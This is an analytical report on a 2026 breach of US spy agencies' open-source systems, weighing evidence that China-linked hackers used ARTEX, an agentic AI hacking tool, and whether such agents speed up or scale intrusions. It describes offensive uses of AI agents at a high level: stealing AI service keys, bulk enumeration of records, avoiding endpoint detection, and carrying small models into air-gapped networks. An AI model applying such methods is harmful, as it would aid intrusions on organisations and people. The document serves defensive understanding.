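If 60 per cent of Chinese hackers and 30 per cent of other hackers use ARTEX, evidence that it was used doubles the odds that Chinese hackers were responsible. An even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If both rates were 60 per cent, the odds would not change. A list of Chinese groups that use ARTEX therefore can't settle who was responsible on its own, because the investigator also needs to know how often other hackers use it.

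The result depends heavily on both rates. If 10 per cent of other intrusions used ARTEX, finding it would raise an even chance that China was responsible to 86 per cent. If 50 per cent did, the chance would rise to 55 per cent. BushidoToken's observations give some reason to think the rate among criminals was still fairly low in November. Established ransomware groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida, which lock or steal victims' data and demand payment, did not seem to be using such tools. But criminals had been adopting ARTEX since the summer, and wider criminal use makes finding the tool weaker evidence of Chinese involvement.

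The investigator's initial estimate matters as much. Using the original rates, an investigator who initially put the probability that China was responsible at 80 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent, while one who started at 20 per cent would raise it to 33 per cent.

Given the target, it seems reasonable to think, before weighing the evidence, that China was more likely than not behind the breach. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in what US analysts look up, while criminals would find less to sell. Chinese hackers also have a long record of targeting US agencies. But agents can test thousands of internet-facing systems regardless of who owns them, so a criminal could have broken into this one by chance. A Russian or Iranian service would also have much the same interest in it as a Chinese one.

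**The other breaches add little evidence about who entered the CIA's system.** The odds should be doubled only once for the use of ARTEX. Doubling them three times, once each for the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, would wrongly turn an even chance into odds of 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If one group was behind all three intrusions, its decision to use ARTEX is a single fact about that group. If different groups were behind them, the use of ARTEX at the FBI is not evidence of who entered the CIA's system. The other breaches would help if they yielded a new kind of evidence, such as a server used against all three victims that investigators could trace to a known group.

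An intruder from another country could also use ARTEX hoping that investigators would blame China. The intruder would give up nothing by doing so, because the tool is free and useful anyway. There is no public evidence that this happened here.

### SpyCloud's server and Beijing's denial

Research by SpyCloud, a Texas security company, may be more useful evidence than the identity of the tool. SpyCloud gave the Times findings from a server that the hackers appeared to rent, according to Constantin. Hackers often rent machines to hide their location, and these machines can hold tools, login records, target lists and copies of stolen files that investigators can compare with earlier attacks.

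BushidoToken writes that WhiteArmor ran ARTEX from the same rented server it had used for its original public website, so researchers could identify the group by its server without inferring anything from the tool.

SpyCloud's research identifies the hackers behind this breach only if they rented the server and used it against the spy agencies' system. The word "appeared" leaves some doubt about the rental. Hosting companies rent the same machine to one customer after another, and criminals resell access to machines they control. A list of targets found on a server would show only whom somebody meant to attack. Investigators would have to match it with the victim's logs to show that the attack succeeded. Chinese-language settings would be weaker evidence still, since many people who read Chinese have no connection with the Chinese government.

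China denies involvement. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said Beijing opposed "politically motivated disinformation" and the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China, according to Pavithran. The denial is almost no help in judging who was responsible, because Beijing routinely denies such accusations and would presumably do so whether or not its hackers were involved. The embassy would also find it hard to rebut evidence that the US has not published.

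### Did the Chinese state direct the hackers?

"China-linked" is a loose term that can cover an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, or an employee of a private company working on that officer's orders. Some people also use it for a criminal who happens to live in China. The Times noted in November that China's intelligence services work with a vast network of contractors, which makes these cases hard for outsiders to tell apart.

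In 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, alleging that the firm sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to the Chinese government. If something similar happened here, Chinese intelligence might have obtained the data without choosing the target. ARTEX makes such speculative hacking easier because a contractor can set agents on many targets and see later which ones yielded data worth offering to a customer.

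US officials have made more specific accusations in other cases. In August 2026 the Justice Department said that a China-based firm ran two platforms involved in hacks of several US institutions, including the department itself, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. It said the firm's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). This gives outsiders a company and a commercial relationship to examine, although a list of clients does not prove that one of them ordered a particular hack.

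In October, ten agencies from seven countries signed a 58-page advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). They named a company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the hackers, listed eight software flaws by catalogue number, and published files of indicators. They still called the hackers "government-linked" rather than government employees.

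Nothing comparable exists for the CIA and ODNI breach. No agency has publicly endorsed the attribution, and no official has publicly identified a company, a client or an order. The White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters on 4 December, and CISA declined to comment. US agencies often take months or years to prepare a formal accusation, so the lack of one twelve days after the disclosure does not suggest that Beijing was uninvolved.

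## Does ARTEX make intrusions faster, cheaper or more numerous?

Investigators have published no measurements from the CIA and ODNI breach, so every real figure below comes from other attacks. Those attacks show fairly clearly that ARTEX and similar tools let hackers attempt more intrusions, and the tools probably make each attempt cheaper. The evidence that the tools make successful intrusions faster is weaker than the headlines suggest, mainly because nobody has published timings for the same hackers with and without such tools.

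### Speed

The most quoted number is the FBI's "under three hours" from initial targeting to privileged access in "some intrusions". It almost certainly comes from Microsoft. The FBI uses the same footnote for this figure and the ConnectWise compromise, and three weeks earlier *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reported that Microsoft had seen Storm-0940 move this quickly "in multiple instances". The figure therefore seems to describe the faster intrusions of one group, which has been active since 2021 and presumably knew how to break into networks long before it had ARTEX.

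The usual measure of speed for human-led intrusions is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from one compromised machine to a second. CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

The FBI's three hours and CrowdStrike's 29 minutes cover different intervals, so the longer time doesn't necessarily mean a slower intrusion. In an invented example, a hacker spends two hours looking for a way into a company and gets into a laptop. The hacker reaches a server 20 minutes later and becomes an administrator 30 minutes after that. The FBI would count 2 hours 50 minutes, from the start of the search to administrator access, while CrowdStrike would count only the 20 minutes between the laptop and the server.

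The comparison is loose in other ways too. CrowdStrike's figure is an average, while the FBI's is an upper limit on some fast cases. CrowdStrike also timed criminals, some of whom probably had help from AI. Storm-0940 is a state-aligned group that broke into cloud accounts, where there may be no second machine to reach. Still, people were already moving very fast once inside a network. If ARTEX saves a lot of time, it probably saves much of it in the search for a way in, which breakout time doesn't include.

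One case fits that idea. *What is ARTEX*, an ABC News explainer on the website of the Los Angeles radio station KJLH, reports a Microsoft finding that ARTEX scanned a code-sharing site and took data from a cloud password vault in five minutes. A person with the right key could also empty a vault in five minutes, and ordinary scanning programs have searched public code for leaked keys for years. The agents probably helped by working out what a key opened and using it immediately, when a person might have left it until the next morning.

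The most dramatic speed figure for ARTEX is the least informative, because password-guessing programs have worked at such rates for decades without AI. According to KJLH, an ARTEX attack on 327 Microsoft accounts peaked at 2,900 login attempts per minute and made more than 111,000 in a day. At the peak rate, 111,000 attempts would take about 38 minutes, so the tool cannot have kept it up for long. The total comes to roughly 340 guesses per account, and Microsoft saw no successful logins.

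It is unclear how much of the campaign that failure covers. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft giving the same rate for sign-in attempts across more than 2,250 tenants, not 327 accounts. Storm-0940 got into many organisations, so if the guessing failed everywhere, it must have got in another way.

Agents may save more time by never stopping. Microsoft wrote that they "can work around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays", as Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, reports, and that they can try several routes at once. Take a job that needs 40 hours of work. One person working eight hours a day needs five days. Four agents working without a break could finish in ten hours if the job divides evenly, even if each agent is no faster than the person. (Again, the numbers are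 invented, and real intrusions rarely divide evenly, because some steps depend on a password or a foothold that an earlier step has to produce.)

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written by two employees of Wiz, a cloud security company that is part of Google, describes an intrusion in which the operator worked along two routes at once. On one route, the operator used stolen credentials to read an organisation's private code, then abused the automated system that builds and tests it. The organisation's cloud trusted that system, so the operator could use it to obtain stored secrets. On the other route, the operator used a token stolen from a single application to take control of the whole group of machines the application ran on. A defender who closed one route would still have had to deal with the other.

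The FBI wrote in its December notice that AI-enabled attacks are "significantly faster than human enabled activity". *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period* (Ghandour, 2026), an article for the Beirut-based digital rights organisation SMEX, says that work which took a skilled hacker days can now take hours. Both claims are plausible, and I expect careful timing would partly confirm them, but neither comes with measurements.

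### Cost

No one has published the price of an ARTEX intrusion, so the argument that it is cheap depends on what its components cost. The software is free. Attackers also don't need the best models available. The security engineer Vehent (2026) writes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the recent campaigns used mid-tier models that anyone can download. Skilled labour used to be the expensive part of an intrusion, and agents replace some of it.

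Stolen keys to AI services cut the cost further, because the provider bills the key's owner for every request. Greig quotes Amazon's investigators, who called the China-linked groups' thefts of such keys a "self-sustaining operation" because the groups used stolen keys to look for more. The groups pay almost nothing for the models, however many targets they try, at least until the victims notice the charges and cancel the keys.

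Attackers still have to rent IP addresses, and somebody still has to look through whatever the agents bring back. In a campaign that McCarthy and Ramati call ARTEX-Harvester, almost every request came from a different home or internet-provider address, with more than 220 addresses used against a single target. Attackers rent these addresses from commercial services so that a victim can't stop them by blocking one. An operator who makes more attempts needs more addresses.

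Ghandour argues that who gets attacked depends on the economics of hacking. Many small organisations used to be safe because attacking them wasn't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time. If an attempt costs a few dollars and doesn't take a week of anyone's time, they lose that protection. The argument holds whatever the exact price, as long as each attempt takes much less labour than before, and the way ARTEX works makes that very likely.

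### Skill

The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful". Guillaume Valadon, head of research at GitGuardian, which finds leaked passwords and keys in code, joked that even his grandmother, who doesn't own a laptop, could use it.

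The attacks on South Korean finance are the best public test of this claim. Seven institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, according to Vehent, and the FBI says about 67,000 people were affected. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) names Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana among the banks attacked, and DeepSeek, GLM and Grok among the models used. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that the company's analysts recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the attackers' infrastructure, which makes the identification of the tool unusually solid.

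The attackers found web addresses that returned sensitive customer details, then changed the identifier in the request and repeated this in bulk. If a request for record 1041 returns one customer's details, a request for record 1042 may return the next customer's. A well-built site checks whether the person asking is entitled to the record. Anyone who has learned the basics of web security could exploit a site that doesn't, but finding such a mistake among thousands of addresses is slow.

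*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike says the attacker may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong but cannot confirm the link. If that is right, one person may have done what once took a small team. But a 26-year-old can be an excellent hacker, so the attacker's age and working alone don't show that ARTEX supplied the skill. The banks' mistakes also made the attacks easier. The headline of *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) comes from CrowdStrike's own view of the attacks. The banks, meanwhile, were promising to spend more on AI-powered security.

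The larger campaigns involved experienced groups. Storm-0940 had been hacking for years before the ConnectWise attack, and Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the data from that attack as consistent with "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to run most of an earlier espionage campaign, with people making only strategic decisions such as choosing targets and approving data theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or autonomous as reported.

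Some of the people running ARTEX are unskilled or careless. McCarthy and Ramati found that exposed consoles often still have the default password, and that agents mark the accounts and machines they create with the word "pentest". Meyers also describes people who don't understand what they are doing. This is good evidence that ARTEX has lowered the skill needed to launch an attack, but much weaker evidence that beginners now succeed against well-defended networks, because the clearest successes so far involve either easy targets or practised attackers.

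### Scale

Published counts of ARTEX consoles have risen quickly, but they measure different things. Lake's count of 1,465 on 5 November and the FBI's figure of over 1,600 for early November both come from Censys internet scans, and cover consoles exposed at around that time. The 8,427 reported by The Hacker News counts every exposed console that another company's scans found between 1 June and 24 November, including those that had since gone offline. Researchers recognised the consoles by their browser-tab icon, which is the same in every version of ARTEX.

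The number of consoles online seems to have nearly tripled from roughly 4,200 in the last week of the longer count. This is a fairer estimate than the fivefold growth in three weeks that these figures might imply, but it is still rough because the scanners differ. The weekly figures are more reliable because they come from a single method. They show fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the developer withdrew the code in October.

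**The number of consoles does not measure the number of victims.** One console can direct attacks on hundreds of organisations, or none. The total includes legitimate testers and counts operators again when they change address. The median console was reachable for only eight days, so some probably belonged to people who tried the tool and lost interest. The total also misses consoles that careful attackers hide behind firewalls, where scans cannot find them.

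TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the roughly 1,400 exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. That share is at best a rough minimum for how many copies are hostile, because attackers may keep their other tools elsewhere and professional testers may keep some of the same tools.

Counts of targets are a better guide to the number of breaches, though they also include failed attempts. According to a Microsoft blog post that Greig quotes, most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access "at many organizations in a brief time". McCarthy and Ramati connect ARTEX-Harvester, one of a dozen campaigns that Wiz tracks, to activity at more than a dozen organisations in about three weeks, with varying confidence. They could link the victims partly because the agents numbered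 their tasks in a sequence that continued from one victim to the next.

The attacks have also spread geographically. *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (Marchive, 2026) traces them to Asia in September and describes them as still spreading in December. Japanese financial institutions were among the early victims. SMEX's researchers saw no exposed consoles in South-West Asia and North Africa, but Ghandour warns that this is little reassurance, because most breaches in the region go unreported and names are often missing because nobody looked.

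Wiz's incident responders received three times as many requests for help as before. By the end of October, Wiz had linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms to attacks by AI agents, and by 23 November it had counted another twenty related incidents. Some of this growth must be real, but the FBI's alert came out during those weeks, and frightened companies are more likely to call for help and to check their records for ARTEX.

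### "Nothing new, just faster"

Meyers and Valadon say that ARTEX exploits old weaknesses. "They haven't come up with new types of vulnerabilities", Meyers told ABC News. He thinks the agents do what people would do, but faster and against more targets, so defenders already know how to stop them. Ghandour agrees that the mistakes are old, but says that organisations used to be able to leave them unfixed for months without consequences, and now an attacker can find them in an afternoon. Vehent adds that the campaigns did not need zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

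They are probably right about the techniques. But old techniques can do much more damage when attempts take little effort, even if each attempt is less likely to work. In an invented example, a skilled hacker has time for 5 careful manual attempts in a month, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. An operator with ARTEX makes 200 automated attempts in the same month, each with a 2 per cent chance.

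expected breaches = number of attempts × chance of success

The manual hacker, with 5 attempts and a 20 per cent success rate, can expect 1 breach. The ARTEX operator, with 200 attempts and a 2 per cent success rate, can expect 4. The agents succeed a tenth as often but make forty times as many attempts, so the expected number of breaches is four times as high. Their success rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent for the operator to expect only as many breaches as the manual hacker.

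Cost can widen the gap. If a manual attempt costs $2,000 in labour and an automated one costs $20 (these prices are also invented), the manual hacker spends $10,000 on five attempts for one breach. The ARTEX operator spends $4,000 on 200 attempts for four breaches, or $1,000 each.

The calculation treats all breaches as equally valuable, but some matter more than others. A skilled hacker might spend the month on five organisations that hold something important, while the agents get into four that happened to be poorly secured. The calculation also assumes 200 different targets. If an operator aims all 200 attempts at one well-defended system, they may all fail for the same reason, and the expected number of breaches could be close to zero.

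Real campaigns seem to combine high volume with low success. The clearest numbers come from an attack that did not use ARTEX, described in The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026). An operator, helped by Claude Code and another AI harness, used a server to scan millions of targets for one known vulnerability and broke into more than 900, a success rate below 0.05 per cent if "millions" means at least two million. Many of the scanned machines presumably never had the flaw, so a scan represents much less effort than an attempt in the example above. The operator then sorted through the access and checked the stolen data, which suggests that human attention had become the scarce resource.

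### Missing failures and interested witnesses

Nobody has published the share of ARTEX attempts that succeed, which would settle the argument. Companies have little reason to announce attacks they block, and may not notice them. Twenty reported breaches could come from a hundred attempts or a hundred thousand, and the tool would look equally alarming in the news. Victims also hide successful attacks, so the number of reported breaches is too low as well. The two omissions do not cancel out, because failed attempts probably far outnumber hidden breaches.

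ARTEX is also easier to recognise than the methods it replaces, because the agent labels its own work "pentest", while a person using the same hacking tools by hand leaves no such label. Investigators therefore now count some attacks as part of an AI wave that they would have left unclassified in 2025.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Amazon, Wiz, Huntress and GitGuardian all benefit when customers take ARTEX seriously, and Wiz's article directs readers to the company's own detection product. Reassuring claims can also benefit these companies. Meyers's assurance that "we know how to defend against this stuff" helps a company that sells the defence, and Microsoft's finding of no successful logins makes Microsoft look good, since its accounts were under attack. SMEX does not sell security products, but Ghandour's main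 figures come from the FBI and The Record, which took several of their own figures from the same companies.

Those companies have the data for a better answer. Microsoft can see failed and successful sign-ins across its cloud, and it tracked Storm-0940 for years before the group adopted ARTEX. It could compare how often the group succeeded, and how long it took to get from a first attempt to privileged access, before and after the change.

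## Has ARTEX changed the threat to intelligence agencies' systems?

Hackers stole a great deal from the US government before AI agents could help them. Those earlier thefts are a useful baseline for judging what ARTEX has changed, because official reviews describe them in far more detail than anyone has provided about the November breach.

### Three thefts without AI agents

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, disclosed a huge theft of personnel and background-check records, which majority staff of the House Oversight Committee reviewed the following year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers reached agencies through a software supplier. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the 2023 theft of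 State and Commerce Department email.

| Breach | Way in | Time inside before discovery | Main known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | A contractor's stolen password | About 11 months | Background-check records on 21.5 million people |
| SolarWinds | A tampered software update | Up to nine months at the agencies | Officials' email, including at the Treasury and Justice Department |
| State and Commerce email | Login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key | At least six weeks | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone |
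| CIA, ODNI and NGA | Unknown | Unknown, probably under five months | Unknown |

At the time of the theft, OPM let most users log in without a second proof of identity. Its staff were already watching one group of intruders and removed them in late May 2014, but didn't notice that a second group had entered on 7 May. The second group took background-check files that summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. The background-check files covered applicants' relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Anyone with the stolen State Department files could compare them with a list of embassy staff, and some of the staff without files might be CIA officers. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution.

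The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which the US government blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service, were patient. They had entered SolarWinds' network by January 2019, and they tested their method with harmless code before hiding a back door in updates that customers began installing in March 2020. The back door could lie dormant for up to two weeks after installation before contacting the hackers. About 18,000 customers received the updates, but the hackers followed up at only nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

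In 2023, hackers linked to China forged login tokens for email accounts using a 2016 Microsoft signing key that the company should have retired. The Cyber Safety Review Board never established how the hackers got the key. State Department staff detected the intrusion through an alert they had written for unusual mailbox access.

The main known losses in all three cases came from unclassified systems. Officials stress that the November breach did not touch classified material, but the most damaging earlier thefts did not either.

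ARTEX could plausibly have helped with parts of this work, since its agents have used stolen passwords and forged login tokens in other attacks. There is no public evidence that agents could have planned the SolarWinds campaign, which involved a year of preparation inside a supplier. The ConnectWise attack shows that a group with ARTEX will go after suppliers, but people chose that target.

The 2026 breach adds little to this record about damage, because officials have disclosed almost nothing about the loss. It may show how quickly hackers can put a new tool to use. ARTEX became public in July, so if the hackers used it to get in, they did so within five months of its release, which also limits how long they could have been inside before they were detected. But they may have been able to get in without it, and an ARTEX agent may have finished the work only a week sooner than a skilled person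 would have.

### What analysts' searches reveal

Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that the raw material in such systems is not a state secret, and that the value for an adversary lies in "seeing what the CIA and ODNI are doing with it". An intruder who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow learns about US "intelligence priorities and blind spots" without opening a classified file.

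Search records can be revealing even without names attached. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

The timing of analysts' searches may matter more to a foreign spy service than their subjects. In a hypothetical case, US analysts have never looked up a small valve factory in western China. Three days after a closed meeting there, they start requesting satellite images of it and searching for its managers' names. A Chinese counterintelligence officer who saw those searches would want to know who had attended the meeting. The searches would put a human source at risk even though they contained only public information.

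Bernstein's argument about blind spots is weaker. If analysts never search for a shipyard on the unclassified system, they may have overlooked it, or they may be following it closely on a classified network. An adversary who moved secret work there because of the missing searches could be making a bad mistake.

Other records could be valuable too. Intelligence services often disguise the accounts and internet connections they use to read foreign websites, so that the sites' owners don't recognize them. An intruder could identify those accounts and connections from a system that stored their details. Staff names and contact details would help with deceptive emails or attempts to recruit someone.

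An intruder who could change data might also mislead the agencies. According to The Straits Times, spy agencies can use open-source material alongside other intelligence. A false shipping record could therefore influence an assessment that also relies on secret sources, although an analyst who checked it against satellite images might spot the error. No official has suggested that the hackers altered any data.

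Bernstein commented by email on the day of the disclosure and did not claim inside knowledge. His argument shows why a foreign service would want to enter this kind of system, but not what was lost in this breach.

The openness that Bernstein says makes these networks hard to secure is partly a design choice. A system that collects web pages must be able to send requests out, but its login page does not have to be open to the whole internet. Its owners can put that page behind another barrier, though this makes logging in less convenient. Even then, the system will download files written by strangers, some of which may be malicious, so it will always be more exposed than a system with no internet connection.

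### Several agencies, less time

Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That speed may be the biggest change for government. Many officials and experts regard the breaches as "a harbinger of a rapidly escalating threat environment", according to a Times passage quoted by Political Wire. They think AI is strengthening both low-level criminals and intelligence agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026).

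The SolarWinds hackers had already broken into nine agencies at once, but they went through one shared supplier after more than a year of work. If one group used ARTEX against the spy agencies' system, the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department, it may have got through three separate sets of defences without relying on a weak point they shared. In that case, agencies could no longer assume that an attacker busy with one of them had less time for the others.

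That inference assumes that the same people were behind all three intrusions and carried them out close together. Officials have published no evidence of either.

If the intrusions did come close together, the same investigators would also have had to divide their time among them. The FBI and CISA help other agencies after a breach, and the FBI had one of its own to deal with. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the December news "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA. AsiaOne reports that the agency has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. Thompson has a political interest in criticizing the administration, but the vacancy is a matter of record. It matters less to the CIA than to the Agriculture Department, because CISA mainly helps civilian agencies.

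In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Amazon executives have warned that attackers using these tools can move quickly and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. Knight (2026) reports in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* that Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, has described attacks that unfold in seconds. Schmidt was speaking at Amazon's own cloud conference, and the interview also covered Amazon's Greenlight, which uses mathematical proofs to check how AI agents behave.

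Faster intrusions are a serious problem for a security team that could have stopped slower ones. For example, a team that needs four hours to examine an alert and disconnect a machine could stop an intruder who takes two days to become an administrator, but not one who takes under three hours, as in the fastest ARTEX cases the FBI described.

OPM, by contrast, had about 11 months to catch its intruders and didn't. The agencies hit through SolarWinds had up to nine months. They struggled to notice the hackers at all, so an extra week would have made little difference. The Amazon executives' warning therefore applies best to organisations that already watch their networks closely. For those that don't, the greater danger is that ARTEX increases the number of attackers they face.

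That danger also predates ARTEX. In February 2026, five months before its release, Amazon reported that a small group of hackers, or possibly one person, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a network and the internet, in five weeks. The hackers exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords and logins without a second check, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). Without ARTEX, someone could still have attacked exposed government systems with other AI tools, but its release probably let more people use the method sooner.

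The techniques used in the ARTEX attacks are less new than Google suggests when it calls the attacks part of "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". But familiar attacks at that speed can still overwhelm a security team whose staffing and procedures are designed for human-speed attacks.

### What speed costs

Joe Lin, who runs the US offensive hacking company Twenty, told Nextgov that operators can move very fast with such tools, "but you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth", as quoted by Constantin. Lin's business gives him relevant experience and also a reason to rate free tools below professional work.

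Stealth matters because many spies want to keep receiving information. If an open-source intelligence system stores a year of searches, an intruder who gets in for one hour can copy all of them and may not mind being discovered the next morning. But the copy starts to go out of date at once, and the agency can warn anyone the searches put at risk. An intruder who remains unnoticed for nine months gets the same year of searches, plus nine months of new ones as analysts type them, and the agency doesn't change its behavior because it doesn't know about the intrusion.

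There is good evidence that ARTEX can be noisy. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds, whereas a person trying to stay hidden might run a few commands and then wait a day. The company's analysts also saw odd "zz" strings and leaked identifiers, which give defenders further clues.

CrowdStrike's study of VAPOR PANDA, the Chinese group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, offers mixed evidence. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents over an 11-day period from 17 October. The agents avoided machines with endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for suspicious behaviour. This stealth suggests that a competent operator can reduce the trade-off Lin describes. CrowdStrike nevertheless published its account on 29 October, 12 days after that period began,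 whereas the SolarWinds hackers had up to nine months inside government networks before anyone exposed them.

The depth of these intrusions is harder to judge. In one of the VAPOR PANDA intrusions, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads text, and the total may count the same notes many times, because a harness can resend them to the model. The agents put a great deal of computation into a single victim, but they may not have understood its work well enough to recognise which files mattered.

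Amazon's warnings about attackers who blend in and Lin's claim that attackers have given up stealth could both be true, because an intrusion can be easy to detect at one stage and hard to detect at another. Agents that test hundreds of web addresses are conspicuous, although on a busy public website their requests may be lost among the daily scans. If they then log in with a real employee's password, their first actions inside may look like ordinary work. They become conspicuous again if they start running a command every 13 seconds.

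An operator can also stop using ARTEX once the agents have found a way in. A person could then take over with quieter tools, delete the agents' files and wait. Lin's trade-off would apply to the entry but not to the months of spying that followed. However, the noisy entry could alert the victim before the hackers settle in.

The OPM case suggests another way noisy attacks could help a spy. OPM's staff were busy with one group of intruders when another got in. If dozens of clumsy ARTEX operators set off alarms at an agency every week, its analysts will have less attention for a group that sets off none. This is speculation in the case of the intelligence agencies, but if it is right, noisy attacks would help even hackers who never run ARTEX.

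Unlike Lin, Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Both could be right about different hackers, because a state-backed group can change its tools to hide better, while a beginner will probably run ARTEX without changing it.

Lin is probably right about most current use of ARTEX, but the absence of any known long ARTEX intrusion is only weak evidence for his view. No intrusion that began with the public version could have lasted 11 months by November, because the tool had existed for less than half that time. Investigators also find noisy intrusions first, so a careful group that used ARTEX to enter a government network in August and is still there would not appear in the evidence.

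The trade-off makes a long, secret stay in the breached system less likely if the hackers kept using ARTEX after they got in. But it does little to prevent a quick theft of whatever the system had stored.

### Are such breaches ordinary?

Jay Clayton's "ordinary course" remark on ABC was about the FBI's crime database. In the same interview he said that cyber incidents had been "part of the American life for a long time". He may not take the same view of the spy agencies' breach. It was not yet public when he spoke, and it is unclear whether he knew of it.

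Earlier breaches partly support his argument, because hackers without AI agents had already done more damage than any now attributed to ARTEX in a federal network.

But a type of incident can be common and still be getting more frequent. Picture a group of agencies with 300 exposed systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. They should expect three breaches. If automated attacks double the chance to 2 per cent, they should expect six, and every one of the six may look much like those of earlier years. An official could truthfully call each of them ordinary while the total doubled. (The figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for federal systems.)

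A breach carried out by ordinary means can also have unusual consequences. The OPM thieves used a routine method, logging in with a stolen password. Outsiders can't tell whether the consequences of the FBI incident were unusual, because Clayton declined to identify an attacker or disclose the scope, according to Prokerala's *FBI incident fuels cyber concerns; Clayton defends chip curbs* (2026). He also called for upgrades to ageing digital infrastructure, so he seems to think government systems are unacceptable as they are.

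The case that ARTEX has materially changed the threat to exposed unclassified systems is stronger than Clayton's remark implies. ARTEX and similar tools let more people test more of these systems more often, and some of the systems hold information that a foreign intelligence service would value. The risk has probably increased most for neglected systems and least for those whose owners already fix flaws quickly and watch for intruders. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the spy agencies' system was neglected or well defended.

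### Why classified networks are different

The arguments about speed and scale apply much less to classified networks such as JWICS. ARTEX starts by looking for machines it can reach from the internet, and a properly separated network has none, so running 200 agents against it is no more effective than running one.

Separation also cuts an AI agent off from its model. If someone carried a malicious program into a classified network on a storage device, the program might run, but it could not query an outside model for instructions. Some agencies also use data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode that lets public information into a classified network can stop anything from coming back out.

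Attackers have reached networks separated from the internet before. In 2008 an infected flash drive in a US military laptop put malicious code on unclassified and classified Defense Department networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed two years later. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian site with no direct internet connection. Its creators had to build in detailed knowledge of the equipment because they could not count on controlling the worm remotely. AI agents are most useful when attackers don't know in advance what a network contains, but that is also when the agents most need contact with their model, which they may not have inside a separated network.

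An attacker could try to include a small AI model with the program sent into an air-gapped network. Small models run on ordinary computers, but they are less capable than the best ones, and a file of several gigabytes is harder to hide than a short program. This method may become more practical as small models improve. It would differ from the ARTEX intrusions that security companies have described, and someone would still have to get the program across the air gap and the stolen data back.

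Separating networks does not protect against a person who already has access, such as an employee who copies secret files. It also does not stop people from moving files between networks, which they do regularly because analysts need public data on classified systems. A hacker who controls an open-source intelligence system could tamper with those files, and the equipment that checks them might miss it. No official has reported that this happened in November.

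The searches that Bernstein worries about can reveal classified information in a simpler way. An analyst may read a secret report on a classified network and then look up its subject on an unclassified one. The search reflects what the analyst read even though no data has passed between the networks, so better barriers between them would not help. Analysts would have to hide their interest, for example by also searching for many irrelevant subjects, but this takes time and may not fool someone who studies the searches patiently.

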